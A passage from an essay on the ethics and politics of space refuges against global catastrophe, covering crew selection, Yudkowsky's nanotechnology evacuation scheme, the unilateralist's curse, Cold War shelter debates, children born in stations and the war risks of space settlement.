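Robin Hanson wanted to sell the right to enter a refuge, with the price showing how likely buyers thought a catastrophe was. Suppose somebody would pay $1 million for a place if disaster were certain, but only $10,000 for a place that is valid next year. If they trust the refuge to work, they think the chance of disaster next year is about 1 per cent. A sudden jump in the price could warn everybody else. But customers who waited for an alarm before entering might bring in the slow-acting germ that worried Jebari. For a station, launching 50 tonnes per person at Sandberg's $1,000 per kilogram would cost $50 million each. Few people could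 pay that, and those who could would not necessarily have the skills needed on Mars.

Switzerland avoided choosing whom to save by making room for everyone. Builders of new homes have had to include a shelter or pay towards a public one. Jebari pointed out that shelters meant to save as many people as possible sacrifice comfort and long-term prospects, and increase the risk of conflict inside. They suit a disaster that ends within months. Nobody could copy the Swiss policy in space, where launching nine million people with 50 tonnes each would cost $45 trillion, even at the $100 per kilogram the banks hope for.

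A station that several countries paid for would probably have national quotas. The partners in the International Space Station divide crew time outside the Russian section roughly by contribution, which gives NASA 76.6 per cent and Canada 2.3 per cent. Dividing 300 places by population would give India and China more than a third of them and leave well over a hundred countries with none. One place for each member of the United Nations would be fairer to small countries, but the crew would be 193 people chosen by nationality.

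The biologist Garrett Hardin, known for his essays on "lifeboat ethics", thought any mixture of races, religions or political groups would be fatal to the colonies O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. He argued that the colonies would be so easy to sabotage that they wouldn't survive quarrels between these groups. The public would demand places for all of them, but Hardin thought only a uniform and obedient community could live there safely, perhaps a religious one like the Hutterites. He also thought independent-minded scientists, including the colony's inventors, would be disastrous residents and couldn't live there.

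Hardin offered no evidence from real crews. Americans and Russians have shared the International Space Station since 2000, including during Russia's war in Ukraine. They are trained professionals who go home after some months, so their example doesn't refute him, but it shows that a mixed crew can run a fragile machine. The fairest workable way to choose a crew is probably a lottery among trained volunteers from several countries, with partners and children included. This would cost more than picking the best candidates and produce a less expert crew.

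### Acting without permission

Yudkowsky admitted that his 1997 evacuation scheme needed some dictatorial powers, but he also suggested seeking popular consent beforehand. He expected that until somebody demonstrated nanotechnology, people would complain that they liked Earth, but he said that at least the evacuation "needn't come as a shock".

The argument for acting alone is that a vote held during the emergency would take far too long. Swiss voters rejected a constitutional article on civil defence in 1957 and accepted a new one only in 1959, while Yudkowsky allowed just three months between nanotechnology and military goo. A parliament could instead decide before the emergency, when the stations are also designed, who may launch one, under what conditions, and who can stop them. But, as Yudkowsky saw, few voters would take the question seriously while nanotechnology was still hypothetical.

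The decision to build a refuge can be public even if, as Jebari suggested, its location is secret. Hiding its existence might also seem necessary, because announcing it would tell rivals about it. The US government hid the Greenbrier bunker for three decades, and most members of Congress didn't know it existed until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992. Such secrecy is therefore possible, but it gave the public no chance to object. A private group in space would have less excuse for it, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their citizens do there.

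A group that acts alone may also be wrong. One of the rules in Yudkowsky's plan was to assume that, in any large group of people, at least one will do the thing you are worried about. Suppose 20 laboratories could each seize control of nanotechnology, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it must. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

Bostrom and Sandberg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 1997, later wrote about this problem with the philosopher Thomas Douglas and called it the "unilateralist's curse". They proposed that someone in this position should give weight to others' decisions not to act.

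Some emergencies justify breaking rules. If goo were already spreading, few people would blame a crew for leaving without a permit. Taking over the world is different, because everyone else would depend on the inventor's promise to give up power afterwards. In ancient Rome, officials sometimes appointed a dictator for an emergency, normally for no more than six months. Nobody would have chosen the ruler in Yudkowsky's scheme or been able to remove him.

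The forced evacuation has little justification even if the scheme's other assumptions are right. Adults who refused to leave Earth would mainly be risking their own lives, since the colonies were supposed to be at least 10 million miles away. The hard case is their children, who would face the same danger without having chosen it.

### Shelters and the fear of a first strike

A privately funded station with willing residents is still other people's business if it leaves the people on Earth worse off. It could make them less safe if its owners lost interest in preventing a catastrophe, or if a rival country thought the owners were preparing to attack.

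Suppose a station removes 4.5 per cent of the risk of extinction, as in the earlier example, but its owners then do less to prevent a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe rises by 5 per cent, the risk of extinction is no lower than it would be without the station, and people outside are in more danger. If the original chance was 1 per cent, it rises to 1.05 per cent, which means an average of four million more deaths in a population of eight billion.

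The danger is greatest when the people with places in the refuge also control the technology. Sutskever's remark about a bunker for OpenAI's scientists would be troubling for this reason if he meant it literally. A sensible rule would bar people who control the technology, and their families, from the refuge. That rule would be a problem for Yudkowsky's station, which was supposed to have a nanotechnology laboratory and would need someone who could run it.

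Americans argued throughout the Cold War about whether shelters made war more likely. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn claimed that a country able to protect its people could stand firmer in a crisis. Opponents of civil defence feared that he was right, and that leaders who expected to survive would take more risks. In 1961 President Kennedy urged families to prepare for nuclear fallout. Two years later he signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so his interest in shelters hadn't ended his interest in prevention, though one president's example is weak evidence of how other leaders would act.

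In the 1970s the argument turned to Soviet shelters. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, warned in 1976 that they could help the Soviet Union threaten a war it expected to survive. The CIA concluded in 1978 that the country had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders and at least a tenth of the people in its cities. The agency didn't believe the shelters would embolden Soviet leaders to deliberately risk a nuclear war, because those leaders couldn't be confident the shelters would work.

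Under President Reagan, American officials planned to evacuate cities during a crisis. Critics said that an evacuation could look like preparation for an attack, and many local governments refused to take part. In the early 1980s the KGB was in fact telling its officers abroad to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, including preparations to shelter or evacuate officials.

So governments do treat protective measures as clues to a rival's intentions. The Cold War doesn't show that such measures cause wars or that they are harmless, since no nuclear war happened and no large country had shelters good enough to make its leaders feel safe. Swiss shelters caused little worry because Switzerland had no nuclear weapons to use from behind them.

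A small station couldn't save a country's population, so it should alarm other governments less than a national shelter programme would. But it could save a ruler's family, and deterrence depends partly on rulers fearing for the people they love. A crew that left in the middle of a crisis would look like one of the Soviet warning signs, while one that had left ten years earlier would seem routine. A crew from rival countries would also cause less alarm, since no government could use the station to save only its own people. Reducing alarm is a better argument for national quotas than fairness, because it benefits people who don't get a place.

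### Children born in a station

The founders of a station can accept its dangers for themselves, but their children can't. Yudkowsky's station depends on those children because it was supposed to grow into a new society.

Nobody consents to being born. The founders might add that these particular children would never have existed if their parents had stayed at home. Parfit called this the "non-identity problem". A choice can seem wrong because of the lives people will lead as a result, yet be worse for none of them, because they would not have been born if the choice had been different. He was sure there was a moral objection to such choices but admitted he hadn't found the principle behind it.

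Roberts thinks people have no duty to have children, but that if they do, they should make things better for those children rather than worse. On her view, a builder who saves money on radiation shielding can't excuse it by saying that the children are lucky to exist.

Nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy on the Moon. Astronauts lose bone and muscle in weightlessness. Jebari noted that nobody had studied infants in weightlessness or lunar gravity, and he wasn't sure that a pregnancy could succeed. Mars has only about a third of Earth's gravity. A spinning station like Ark I would avoid this risk, which is a moral argument for its expensive wheels.

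The children would also have less freedom than most people on Earth. If the station needs three people for each of 100 essential skills, a girl who wanted to be a musician might have to repair pumps. If mothers are 28 on average, women would need about 3.5 surviving children each for the population to grow by 2 per cent a year. The founders could agree to have that many, but their daughters might not want to. On Roberts's view, the daughters would be free to refuse, even if the species ended with them. Someone who accepts Parfit's comparison might find it much harder to say that they are free to refuse, though it doesn't follow that anyone may force them to have children.

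The founders could avoid most of these problems by waiting to have children. Before a catastrophe, adult crews could take turns on the station, as in Jebari's bunker, and have no children there. They would keep frozen embryos and start families only if Earth was lost, when parents could not have given their children a better home. But the crew would then be relying on a station where nobody had given birth or raised a child. Somebody has to raise the first children there before Earth is lost to find out whether the station can sustain a society, and those children should be able to leave.

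### Whether settling space makes war more likely

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large settlements in space would increase the danger to humanity. He expects rivalry between worlds that share no government and diverge politically and eventually biologically. He also worries about asteroids, because anyone who can push one away from Earth can also push one towards it, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994.

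Ark I, for example, needed 2.9 million tonnes of rock for shielding, about as much as two rocky asteroids 100 metres across. If one of them hit the Earth at 20 kilometres a second, it would release the energy of about 70 megatons of TNT, more than the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. The builders could take the rock from the Moon instead, or bring it in small loads, but rivals would have to trust them to do so. An impact of that size could destroy a city but not humanity, so Deudney's fear is more serious once settlers can move much larger objects.

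In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres expects space settlers to spread out and eventually evolve into many species with different values and powerful weapons. The distances would be too great for one government to keep order, and no society could be sure what the others intended, so each would have a reason to attack first. Torres concludes that humanity should put off colonising space for as long as possible.

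This argument is strongest for settlements around different stars, where exchanging messages takes years. A message from Earth reaches Mars in 22 minutes at most, so people there could negotiate, sign treaties and accept inspectors. Distance may also favour defenders, as Sandberg has argued. A station of 300 people with worn-out pumps is no threat to a planet unless it has an assembler, as Yudkowsky's crew was supposed to.

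Deudney and Torres compare a future in space with one in which people stay safely on Earth. That comparison no longer applies once everyone on Earth is dead, and anyone who shares Parfit's view would then prefer a risk of war between the survivors' descendants to certain extinction. Before the catastrophe, a single station under international inspection would add little to the danger. The danger would grow afterwards, because survivors who want to be safe from a single accident should build many stations far apart, and Torres expects war under those conditions.
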